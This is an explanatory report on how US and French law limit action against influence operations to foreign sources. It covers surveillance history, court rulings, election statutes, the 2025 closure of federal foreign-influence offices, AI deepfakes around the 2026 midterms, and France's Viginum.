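# Legal mandates that depend on whether content is foreign or domestic, and what AI does to them

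## Why the law asks whether a message is foreign

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape public opinion or a political decision. Governments have long run them against one another, and parties, companies and activists run them at home. In many democracies, an intelligence service or election-security office may investigate, expose or disrupt a covert campaign from abroad but has little or no power over an identical campaign run by citizens. An origin test is a legal condition that lets a body act only if content or conduct is foreign.

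Origin tests date from a time when foreign propaganda often came by post or shortwave radio and left some trace of where it started. There were always exceptions, such as a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that bribed newspaper editors to report that the United States had invented HIV (Clarke, 2024, *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age*). Generative AI, software that makes text, images and video on request, makes hiding a message's origin affordable for anyone. An operator (whoever makes the content and runs the accounts) can now produce fluent American English and plausible American faces from any country.

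The distinction between foreign and domestic messages is old in international law. *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) describes a ban on propaganda that one state aims at another's people to stir up revolt or strife, and traces it back to the French Revolution. The ban protects sovereignty, so a country's own citizens cannot violate it by arguing among themselves. Smulders concedes that it is uncertain how far the ban applies online. American law, which has developed the distinction in the most detail, has two reasons of its own. It aims to keep spy agencies out of domestic politics, and it gives people abroad a weaker claim to free speech than residents.

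### Keeping spy agencies out of domestic politics

The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and denied it any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", in the current code's wording as quoted by PolicyRisk, a policy reference site. A 1946 directive for the agency's predecessor, which the CIA reproduces in its history, already contained a similar ban. The motive was partly bureaucratic. Clark Clifford, an aide to President Truman, complained that a draft bill failed to distinguish "intelligence" from "foreign intelligence". According to the State Department's history, he feared people would suspect the new body of trying to control the FBI.

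US agencies did not keep foreign intelligence work separate from domestic surveillance. The fullest record is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters inside the United States. The FBI spent more than twenty-five years investigating whether the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. The committee found that officials repeatedly began a program with a narrow aim, such as identifying foreign spies, and widened it until it covered lawful politics. One witness, who in 1970 had coordinated an effort to widen such work, described the shift in targets from "the kid with a bomb" to "the kid with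 the bumper sticker of the opposing candidate".

Among these programs, Operation CHAOS bears most directly on origin tests because it investigated origin. The CIA began it in 1967 under White House pressure for intelligence about foreign influence on antiwar, racial and other protest, according to the bookseller Librería Elías's summary of a reprint of the committee's findings. To look for that influence, the agency had to watch the protesters. By 1973 it had indexed some 300,000 people and kept separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups. An origin test restrains an agency that already knows who is foreign, but an agency that has to find out may treat the test as a reason to investigate.

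Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must ordinarily show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is a US person (chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever located), the judge may not base that finding solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as speech. President Johnson had asked the FBI to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line. Under FISA, a resemblance between the two cannot by itself justify a wiretap, because the government needs evidence of a relationship with a foreign power.

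Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in December 1981, added limits that still apply to the intelligence agencies. Agencies other than the FBI may collect some foreign intelligence inside the country, but not in order to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. The order also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. That rule restricts the government's own influence operations, even when the message is true or the cause is good.

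Under these limits, officials must decide who is foreign before they may look closely, but often they cannot tell until they have looked. Surveillance law deals with part of this problem by applying a presumption to people whose status is unknown.

### Weaker rights for speakers abroad, full rights for listeners at home

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that Treasury officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card. If the addressee did not return it within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the item and assumed that the addressee wanted nothing similar. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after officials held a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck the law down because it required people to ask the government in writing for their own mail.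 Justice Douglas wrote that this was likely to deter people such as teachers without tenure, who might fear disaster if officials learned what they read.

*Lamont* was the first decision to hold that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of the speaker's, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*. The justices did not rule on the sender's rights. Justice Brennan, concurring, wrote that the cases might have been "troublesome" if the addressees had relied on the sender's rights, because they would then have had to show that the Constitution protects propaganda prepared abroad for a foreign government.

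*Meese v. Keene* (1987) partly settled what the government may do short of holding the mail. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who act in the United States for a foreign government, party or other foreign principal to register and disclose whom they act for. At the time, it also required them to label any material that counted as "political propaganda", and the Justice Department put three Canadian government films about nuclear war and acid rain in that category. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films without the stigma of that term. He presented a Gallup poll in which 49.1 percent of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown such films.

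The Supreme Court accepted that Keene risked real harm but ruled against him, 5–3. Justice Stevens wrote that the fault in *Lamont* was the "physical detention of the materials", whereas nobody had kept the films from Keene, and disclosure gave audiences more information to judge them by. The ruling is narrower than people sometimes think. It approved Congress's use of the words "political propaganda", but the constitutionality of the registration and labelling duties was not in dispute.

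Foreign citizens who speak inside the United States hold an intermediate position. The leading case is *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), decided by a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to three candidates and hand out flyers for President Obama in Central Park. Federal law forbids campaign contributions and spending by all foreign citizens except lawful permanent residents. The panel upheld the ban under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional standard, reasoning that a nation may exclude foreign citizens from "activities of democratic self-government". The Supreme Court affirmed without hearing argument in January 2012, according to the Federal Election Commission.

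Kavanaugh relied on older cases that let states reserve jobs such as police officer or schoolteacher for citizens, and *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls the result's foundations "shaky". The objection has some force, since handing out leaflets in a park looks more like speech than like police work. But Kavanaugh reasoned that an act aimed directly at an election's outcome is both speech and participation in government.

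He also read the ban narrowly, as covering contributions and "express advocacy", meaning messages that a reasonable person could only take as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Foreign citizens remain free to speak on issues. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* objects that a foreign government can therefore spend millions in secret as long as its advertisements avoid certain phrases.

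The rule is blunter for foreigners outside the country. In the Supreme Court's *Agency for Int'l Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), American charities that fight HIV overseas objected to a funding condition that required their foreign affiliates to oppose prostitution. The Court had already freed the American organisations from the condition in 2013. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, and that a separately incorporated body is a separate legal person. The affiliates therefore had no speech rights, although they shared the charities' names and logos. Justice Breyer, dissenting, answered that audiences attribute speech based on who seems to be speaking, "not on corporate paperwork they will never see". Covert propaganda depends on viewers judging the speaker by the profile picture, whereas the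 majority's rule depends on where the real speaker is located and incorporated.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a social media company. It wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what ByteDance, the app's Chinese-based parent, expresses abroad, but that an effective ban would burden the expression of 170 million American users. The Court upheld a law that required TikTok to leave Chinese control or close in the United States, and its reason was the data the app collects. The government had also argued that China might secretly alter what users see, but the Court declined to rely on that argument. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the judgment, welcomed that decision, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He added that Americans may choose to work with a foreign adversary in deciding what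 to say. The Court has yet to decide whether hidden foreign persuasion alone justifies restricting a channel that Americans use.

Clarke, a former national security official, draws the usual conclusion from this body of law, that because foreign powers lack First Amendment rights, the government can act against their disinformation if it can clearly establish that a state is behind it. That requires attribution, a judgement, made with some confidence, about who the operator and the principal are (the principal is the government, party, firm or person the operation is run for). It also requires agreement on what would make the operation foreign, and there is no such agreement in the statutes and cases.

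### Five meanings of "origin"

Suppose that shortly before an American election, a video appears in which poll workers seem to burn ballots. A contractor in one country made it with an AI video generator, and the government of a second country paid for it. The contractor posted it from an account that appears to belong to an American, and a popular US influencer who believes the video is real shared it. Investigators usually know less than this, but even with all these facts, whether the video is foreign depends on how a law defines the word.

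| Meaning of "origin" | Where a law or ruling uses it | Origin of the ballot video |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator is | The 2020 ruling on speech abroad, together with place of incorporation | The contractor's country |
| The operator's nationality | The campaign-spending ban in *Bluman* | The contractor's country, if its staff are citizens there |
| Who directs or pays | FARA; the TikTok law, through "control" | The paying government's country |
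| Where the content is published | None of the laws above, by itself | The United States, as far as a viewer can tell |
| Where, or with what tool, it was generated | The 1962 postal law | Depends on the generator |

A person can be foreign by location but not by nationality, or the reverse. If the contractor hires an American who has moved abroad, she remains a US person under surveillance law, so an agency that may freely watch her foreign colleagues needs far stronger grounds to watch her. Bluman worked in New York, but the spending ban treated him as foreign because of his nationality.

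Direction and payment come closest to what people usually mean when they call propaganda foreign. They underlie the US statutory term "foreign malign influence", which covers hostile efforts by, for, or with substantial support from certain governments. They are also the hardest facts to see from outside, because the contractor is a proxy, a firm that acts for someone else and hides their role. An investigator who traces the account to the contractor's office will know that the operator is foreign but may still blame the wrong government.

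The place of publication can most easily mislead, because the contractor chose an American-looking account for that purpose. Congress addressed a cruder version of this trick in 1962 with a postal law that covered foreign-printed propaganda even when it was mailed inside the United States. The law applied to matter that "originates or which is printed or otherwise prepared in a foreign country", if it also came from, or on behalf of, one of a set of disfavoured countries.

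An inspector could once learn a good deal about who was speaking from where a pamphlet was printed. Where an AI video was generated, or with which tool, is much weaker evidence. If the contractor rented an American company's generator, the footage may have been made in a data centre in Virginia, and a test based on the place or the tool would classify the video as American. If the contractor downloaded a model that developers in a third country had released to the public, a test based on the tool would attribute the video to a country that had no part in the affair.

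Little of American campaign-finance law applies to the video. It doesn't tell anyone how to vote and might not name a candidate, so on Kavanaugh's reading the ban on foreign spending probably wouldn't cover it. FARA applies to agents who act within the United States, and the contractor never enters the country.

Unlike the contractor, the influencer is a domestic amplifier, a resident who spreads foreign material by choice, without direction or payment. The influencer's copy of the video is American by location, nationality, direction and place of publication, and the influencer has a full right to post it. Followers also have a right to receive it, which since *Lamont* does not depend on the rights of whoever made the video. This may also be the copy that most Americans see.

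## How US law tests for foreignness, and who may act

The United States separates foreign influence from domestic politics mainly through three federal rules. One statute defines what an intelligence office studies, another bans foreign spending in elections, and an executive order lets the Treasury freeze assets. None of them lets an official take down a post, and each defines "foreign" differently.

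### A hostile effort by a covered government

In December 2019 Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies. Section 3059 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines foreign malign influence as a "hostile effort" undertaken by the government of a covered country, at its direction, on its behalf or with its "substantial support". The effort must aim to influence public opinion within the United States, or the policies or activities of federal, state or local government, including elections.

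The covered countries are Russia, Iran, North Korea, China and any other country that the Center's director "determines appropriate". The list does not name Cuba, although US intelligence agencies found that it had tried to help or hurt particular candidates in 2022 (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). A Cuban operation therefore meets the definition only if the director has added Cuba.

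Section 3059 also does not cover operations without government backing. In September 2026 officials indicated that AI tools had brought a wider variety of actors into American election campaigns, including Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. Iran's general support for Hezbollah might not bring a Hezbollah operation under the section, because the words "substantial support" apply to the operation itself, and the section does not define how much support is substantial.

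In other respects the definition is very broad. It covers "overt or covert means" and doesn't require the content to be false, so an open broadcast by Russian state television can qualify. This breadth matters less than it would in a criminal law, because section 3059 carries no penalty. It instructs the Center to analyse intelligence and to warn Congress and federal officials in policymaking positions. It doesn't mention warning the public, or the state and local officials who run American elections.

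### Foreign money in elections

The spending ban upheld in *Bluman*, 52 U.S.C. 30121, depends on who is paying. It covers direct and indirect payments in elections at every level of government. It applies to foreign governments, parties and companies as well as individuals, and nobody may solicit or accept money that it covers. An investigator therefore doesn't have to show that a government was involved. A Russian dentist who uses her own savings to buy advertisements against a senator breaks the law, even though her advertisements are not foreign malign influence.

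Federal Election Commission rules also bar foreign nationals from taking part in anyone else's decisions about election spending. The American subsidiary of a foreign company can still run a political committee, but citizens or permanent residents must make the committee's decisions.

In covert funding, noncitizens typically give to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for independent campaigning, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). Investigators can sometimes trace such payments. In 2021 a New York jury convicted Lev Parnas, a Florida businessman, of campaign finance crimes that included channelling a Russian businessman's money into American races. The evidence included wire transfers of $1 million.

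Influence operations on social media leave less of a trail because an operator can reach many voters without the kind of payment that led to Parnas's conviction. Generating a video costs very little, and posting it is free. On Kavanaugh's narrow reading, the ban also does not cover messages that stop short of urging a vote. The statute separately bans foreign spending on "electioneering communications", which name a candidate shortly before a vote, but that ban covers only broadcast, cable and satellite messages, so it does not apply to a video on X.

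Some of the Russian material of 2026 came closer to what the ban covers. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes AI-generated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging viewers not to vote for Democrats. A prosecutor would still have to identify who paid for the clips and find a way to bring that person to court. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the ban in civil cases, lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could not open investigations without one.

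Prosecutors have used a less direct charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States. In February 2018 Special Counsel Robert Mueller made it the central charge against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian firm that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. He alleged a conspiracy to obstruct the agencies that enforce election law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act and visa rules. Because the charge rested on the lies that kept those agencies from doing their work, he did not have to prove that each post was an illegal expenditure.

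### Sanctions for election interference

Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in September 2018, requires the Director of National Intelligence to assess, within 45 days after a federal election, whether a foreign government or its agent acted with the intent or purpose of interfering. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security then have another 45 days to report whether any interference materially affected election or campaign infrastructure. The Treasury may freeze the assets of foreign persons who took part in interference, sponsored it, concealed it or materially assisted it.

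The order defines interference as "covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful" action by a foreign government, or by someone acting as its agent or on its behalf. The action must have the purpose or effect of influencing the election, altering its result or undermining confidence in it. The order is not limited to listed countries, so a covert campaign by Cuba would qualify. Open propaganda qualifies only if it is unlawful or deceptive in some other way.

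Executive Order 13848 uses "interference" more broadly than intelligence officials and the Council on Foreign Relations do. They use "influence" for attempts to sway voters and "interference" for attempts to disrupt voting or change the count. When officials say they have seen no interference, they usually mean that nobody has tampered with the voting or the count. Under the order, a fake video made for the Russian government to turn voters against a candidate is also interference.

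Treasury officials used the order this way on December 31, 2024, when they sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that they said worked at the direction of Russian military intelligence. The center had used generative AI to fill a network of imitation news sites, and had set up its own server for the AI tools to avoid depending on foreign hosting companies that might cut it off. Sanctions suit a case like this because the Treasury can act on classified evidence and does not need a defendant in custody. They have little effect on an operator who has no American assets and does not want to travel.

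The three tests sort the same conduct differently. The table applies their wording to five simple cases.

| Case | Foreign malign influence (section 3059) | Foreign spending ban (section 30121) | Interference (Executive Order 13848) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state television openly criticises a candidate | Yes, if hostile | Only if it urges a vote | No, unless it deceives or breaks the law |
| A Russian citizen in Moscow, acting alone, buys advertisements urging a vote against a candidate | No | Yes | No |
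| Cuba's government secretly runs accounts that attack a candidate | Only if the Center's director has added Cuba | Only if it pays for appeals to vote | Yes |
| An American takes secret Russian government money to attack a candidate online | Yes | Only if the posts urge a vote | Yes, but the Treasury can sanction only the foreign participants |
| An American shares the same attack unprompted | No | No | No |

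To fill in any row, an official must already know who acted and for whom. Neither a person who sees the last two posts on a phone nor an analyst who has only the posts can tell them apart.

### How a suspicion became a public warning

Section 3059 made the Foreign Malign Influence Center the government's main analyst of foreign influence. The executive branch added a notification framework for deciding whether to tell the public about an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024) describes how the framework worked.

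1. Officials obtained indications of foreign interference. The Center then convened a Credibility Assessment Group, a panel from the intelligence agencies, to evaluate the intelligence.
2. On occasion the panel sent its assessment to an Experts Group of senior representatives from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Experts Group considered whether to recommend a public notice.
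3. If it did, the Director of National Intelligence convened a Leaders Group of cabinet secretaries and the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and CISA, or their deputies. The Leaders Group made the final decision, including what to say and when.
4. If the Experts Group recommended against a public notice, the FBI could still take the lead in notifying the organisations concerned.

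Origin mattered most at the first step. If analysts had a damaging video but did not know who had made it, they had no indication of foreign interference and so no reason to convene the panel. Once convened, the panel decided whether the evidence of foreign involvement was good enough to rely on. The later groups could weigh other matters, such as whether a warning would draw attention to a little-noticed falsehood.

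A 2018 Justice Department policy is more explicit. It allows the department to publicly identify a foreign influence operation only when it can attribute the activity to a foreign government "with high confidence". The policy excludes disinformation from unknown sources, just as it excludes disinformation from domestic sources not working for a foreign government.

A 2024 case closely resembles the imaginary ballot video. On October 24, a video spread that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials knew what their own ballots and envelopes looked like, and they said the same day that the video was fake. The next day, ODNI, the FBI and CISA announced that Russian actors had made it. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, their name for a Russian operation that stages scenes with performers and passes the results to influencers,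 according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

The county could correct the record without knowing who had made the video, but the intelligence agencies had a reason to speak only because they could name a foreign source. They also told voters that a foreign government's operatives wanted them to distrust the count, which the county could not have done. According to Matishak, ODNI and other agencies issued public statements about foreign threats during the 2024 campaign, sometimes more than once a week.

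### Four offices and how they closed or shrank

The Center depended on other offices to find operations and to act on what it learned. Four offices handled most federal work on foreign influence, and between December 2024 and August 2025 the government closed or cut back all four.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center worked abroad. In 2016 Congress told it to expose and counter foreign propaganda that threatened American interests, and it did so by publishing analyses, funding researchers and coordinating with allied governments. In 2024, for example, it described a Russian campaign to spread health disinformation in Africa. It had about 120 staff and a budget of about $61 million. Its legal authority expired on December 23, 2024, after Republicans in Congress opposed an extension. The department moved some of the work to a smaller successor office, which Secretary of State Marco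 Rubio closed in April 2025.

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, founded in 2017, was the only one of the four with investigators who could work cases inside the United States. It brought together agents from the bureau's counterintelligence, cyber and criminal divisions, briefed targets of foreign operations, and passed information about suspect accounts to social media companies. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in a memorandum of February 5, 2025, citing "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". FBI agents can still open a counterintelligence case on an influence operation, but the bureau no longer has the standing group that connected such cases and dealt with the companies.

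The same memorandum limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. This made prosecution less likely even for an operation with a proven foreign principal.

CISA, which Congress established within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, has no power to investigate or punish anyone. It helped election officials by providing advice, security testing and a channel to federal intelligence. On Election Day 2024 it ran a physical and digital war room, briefed reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation, according to the *New York Times* as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

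In February 2025 CISA put its election staff on leave and paused its election work for a review. Swenson (2026) reports in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that the administration later cut about 1,000 employees across the agency and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped state and local election officials.

The Foreign Malign Influence Center was the last to close. Congress created it in 2019, but it did not open until September 2022. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. The plan dissolved the Center as a separate office and moved its core functions elsewhere in ODNI.

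The law gave Gabbard little support for this. Section 3059 states that "there is" a Center and lets the Director terminate it only after December 31, 2028. Even then, the Director must first explain to Congress which other offices can and will do its work. The section was still in the published US Code in spring 2026, so the Center continued to exist in law after it had stopped operating as a distinct office. As a result, the statute leaves the choice of additional covered countries to the director of an office that no longer functions.

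### Did these offices police Americans?

The administration explains most of these decisions by saying that the offices had used foreign propaganda as a pretext for controlling Americans' speech. In Executive Order 14149, signed on his first day back in office, President Trump accused the previous administration of infringing Americans' speech "under the guise" of fighting misinformation, and he barred federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging any citizen's speech. Rubio said that the State Department's office had spent millions of dollars to censor the Americans it was supposed to serve. In its fact sheet on the 2025 cuts, ODNI called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and said that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech.

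Evidence supports the case, and the most serious example concerns the FBI. Before the 2020 election, its officials warned social media companies to expect foreign governments to leak hacked material. That October, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, had left at a repair shop. Twitter temporarily blocked links to the story, and Facebook reduced its reach while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, and the story was not a Russian operation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the company should not have demoted it.

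The complaint about CISA is different because it concerns work in which the agency did not apply an origin test. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded election officials' reports of false voting information to the platforms, a practice that staff called switchboarding. An official who reported a post with the wrong polling date did not need to know who had written it, and many such posts come from Americans.

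Critics of the State Department's office point to its $100,000 grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites for advertisers. The Index's list of the ten riskiest American outlets consisted largely of conservative and libertarian publications. Two of them, *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*, joined Texas in suing the department in 2023. Officials answered that the grant had paid for work on disinformation overseas. Even if that is right, restricting what a grant pays for does not stop the recipient from rating American publications with other money.

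People who defend the offices reply that the platforms made their own decisions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely responsible for the restrictions on their posts. The Court did not decide whether the pressure itself was lawful. Defenders also dispute the claim that the Foreign Malign Influence Center was redundant. When Gabbard announced the cuts, Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, argued that the Center existed to solve the problem of redundancy by sorting through the assessments of many agencies.

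The FBI and CISA are accused of acting without first finding that content was foreign. FBI officials warned of a foreign threat in general terms, and the companies applied the warning to a particular domestic story. A stricter test would have helped there. The notification framework was stricter because it required a panel to assess specific intelligence before anyone considered telling the public.

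There is less public evidence for the charge against the Center itself, and its 2024 warnings concerned operations that the agencies attributed to Russia, Iran or China. The worry isn't baseless, though. The Center had a unit for partnerships with private companies, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers ask how well the agencies were protecting Americans' civil liberties, because influence campaigns "by their nature" reach broad sections of the population. An alternative was to keep the Center but forbid it to discuss individual posts with platforms. Instead, the 2025 reorganisation removed the office that ran the origin test and ended the warnings that depended on it.

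### Warnings before the 2026 midterms

Congress expected to receive an intelligence report on foreign threats to the November 2026 elections in May, 180 days before the vote. The administration delivered it in September, according to Matishak. Officials from the National Security Agency, the FBI, ODNI and CISA then briefed congressional staff and lawmakers. They said they would write two more classified reports before the election but release no further declassified information or warnings to the public.

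The agencies had reached a conclusion about origin by then. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) cites a September 18 *New York Times* report that, according to classified assessments from recent months, the Kremlin had authorised an influence campaign against the midterms. In 2024 such a finding could have gone to the Experts Group for a possible public notice, though no law required officials to publish one. Agencies may warn voters after finding a foreign origin, but under the 2026 policy they did not.

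CISA's plan for protecting election infrastructure came out on September 24, 40 days before the vote, but Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised it by mid-August. The threats Swenson lists from it include software flaws, attacks on voter registration databases, insiders and bomb threats. All of these threaten how an election is run, whereas most of the foreign activity officials were describing to Congress was aimed at voters' opinions. Election officials said the help had come too late, and some had already paid private firms for services.

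The gaps extended beyond CISA. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners while AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts but had fewer ways to pass on what they knew.

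Groups outside the government filled part of the gap. In early September the Bot Blocker project, which follows pro-Russian accounts, warned about the celebrity deepfakes and attributed them to a Russian bot network known as Matryoshka. On October 20 an X account only weeks old posted two videos with a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Researchers at Clemson University and several other groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, which they had also linked to the Bucks County video. In 2024 the government had announced within a day that such a video came from Russia, but this time the public attribution came from academics and private companies.

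It is hard to say how far the videos reached. Alethea, a threat intelligence company, counted roughly 857,000 views of one Texas video within 24 hours, according to NPR. X suspended the account that first posted it and one of the large accounts that reshared it. According to Meduza's summary of its reporting, Bloomberg found that Russian bots on X inflate their view counts. Some clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. A warning based on the raw numbers could have exaggerated the operation's success and helped its operators, and an agency with better data would have been well placed to point this out.

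The nearest thing to an official public warning came from two opposition lawmakers on October 21, when Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, told reporters about a new classified assessment. It found that Russia was trying to damage the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts (Matishak 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said nothing suggested that any country had the capability or intent to interfere with the voting itself. According to NPR, the two lawmakers also said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

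Because the assessment stayed classified, voters could learn about it only from politicians whose own party was the main target. The cabinet officers who decided on notices in 2024 were also partisan appointees, but their statements followed a review by career analysts and were issued in the agencies' names. In September, Himes had urged the agencies to publish an unclassified version of their analysis before the election so that Americans would know what to watch for.

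Officials did not publicly report any major foreign disruption on Election Day. An election security centre reported limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one polling place in Ohio. Equipment problems in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Such claims can harm public confidence as much as a Russian video can, but they fall outside the definitions in section 3059 and Executive Order 13848 unless a foreign government is behind them.

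The next official judgement under that order is due by December 18, 2026, 45 days after the midterms. It goes to the president and senior cabinet members, and the order does not require a public version. In 2025, intelligence agencies finished their classified review of the 2024 election, which found influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China but no successful interference. The review was supposed to be declassified that year, but it was still not public in late September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterms.

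## Foreign-only mandates in other democracies

American officials needed some sign of foreign involvement before they could convene the panel that led to a public warning. France, Sweden, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union also give certain bodies powers or duties that depend on a foreign connection. They differ in how close that connection must be and whether a body may start looking before it has evidence of one.

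| Country | Body | Origin test | Standard of proof | What the body may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Viginum | A foreign state or other foreign entity is directly or indirectly involved | Clues from open sources, with no fixed threshold | Collect public posts, publish findings, alert platforms |
| Sweden | Psychological Defence Agency | Foreign influence aimed at Sweden or its interests | No fixed threshold | Analyse, warn, train and advise |
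| Canada | Canadian Security Intelligence Service | Harmful foreign-influenced activity that is clandestine, deceptive or threatening | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Investigate and advise the government |
| Canada | Rapid Response Mechanism Canada | Manipulation by a foreign state | Analysts' judgement of likelihood | Monitor open sources and report |
| United Kingdom | Criminal courts | Conduct for a foreign power, or meant to benefit one | Beyond reasonable doubt | Imprison for up to 14 years |
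| United Kingdom | Platforms, supervised by the regulator Ofcom | The same | Reasonable grounds to infer | Remove content; Ofcom can fine platforms with poor systems |
| European Union | European External Action Service | A scale from official state channels to channels that merely align with a state | Stronger evidence for a closer link | Publish analysis and share it with member states |

Bodies with harsher powers require stronger evidence. A British court can imprison people, so it must be nearly certain, while the French and EU bodies mostly publish what they find and can rely on weaker evidence.

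### France: deception first, origin second

In July 2021 the French government created Viginum, a service that looks for foreign digital interference and had 56 staff at the end of 2024. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. Under its founding decree, an operation counts as foreign digital interference only if it meets four criteria:

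1. The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
2. Someone spreads it, or intends to, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
3. It could harm the nation's fundamental interests.
4. A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is directly or indirectly involved.

The definition covers more actors than the American one, because a foreign company or militia qualifies even if no government supports it. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, told Pédech for *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026) that foreigners who stir up French politics only to earn advertising money often meet all four criteria.

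It covers less conduct, however, because open propaganda fails the second criterion. Nicolas Roche, who heads the General Secretariat, said that members of President Trump's political movement, for example, rarely engage in covert interference because someone with 60 million followers has no need to hide. His remarks are in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026), the record of a closed hearing in the lower house of parliament. Jérémie Iordanoff, a Green deputy, objected that open influence and covert interference have the same result if both change voters' opinions, and asked why France has no observatory for influence. France leaves open attacks mainly to the foreign ministry, which can answer them in public.

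The first criterion is less strict than it looks. Marc-Antoine Brillant, Viginum's head, told the same hearing that about 80 percent of operations exploit true material and only 20 percent invent falsehoods. When the material is true, the case for calling an operation interference depends mostly on how people spread the material, for example through fake accounts.

Viginum doesn't need a sign of foreign involvement before it collects data. A second decree, issued in December 2021, let it gather publicly accessible posts from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. A published list named 16 such services, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and Google Search. Viginum could not enter closed groups, read private messages or use facial recognition, and had to delete what it collected within four months.

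In early 2026 the government merged the two decrees. It dropped the visitor threshold because some operations begin on very small platforms, and it let Viginum keep data slightly longer. In return, an ethics and scientific committee gained more power to supervise the daily collection. The committee includes judges, journalists and researchers, but it is part of the General Secretariat that runs Viginum. The national data protection authority provides an outside check and had to approve the change.

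Roche told deputies that the foreign-only remit prevents mass surveillance of "what the French say to the French about the French". In practice, the remit limits what Viginum publishes more than what it examines. In its activity report for 2024, Viginum (2025) counted 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The other 85 may have been French, or they may have failed another criterion, but Viginum had to examine them to find out. The CIA faced the same problem in Operation CHAOS. Viginum's safeguards against a similar outcome are that it has no wiretapping powers, must delete data by a deadline, and focuses on how content is distributed instead of the opinions it expresses.

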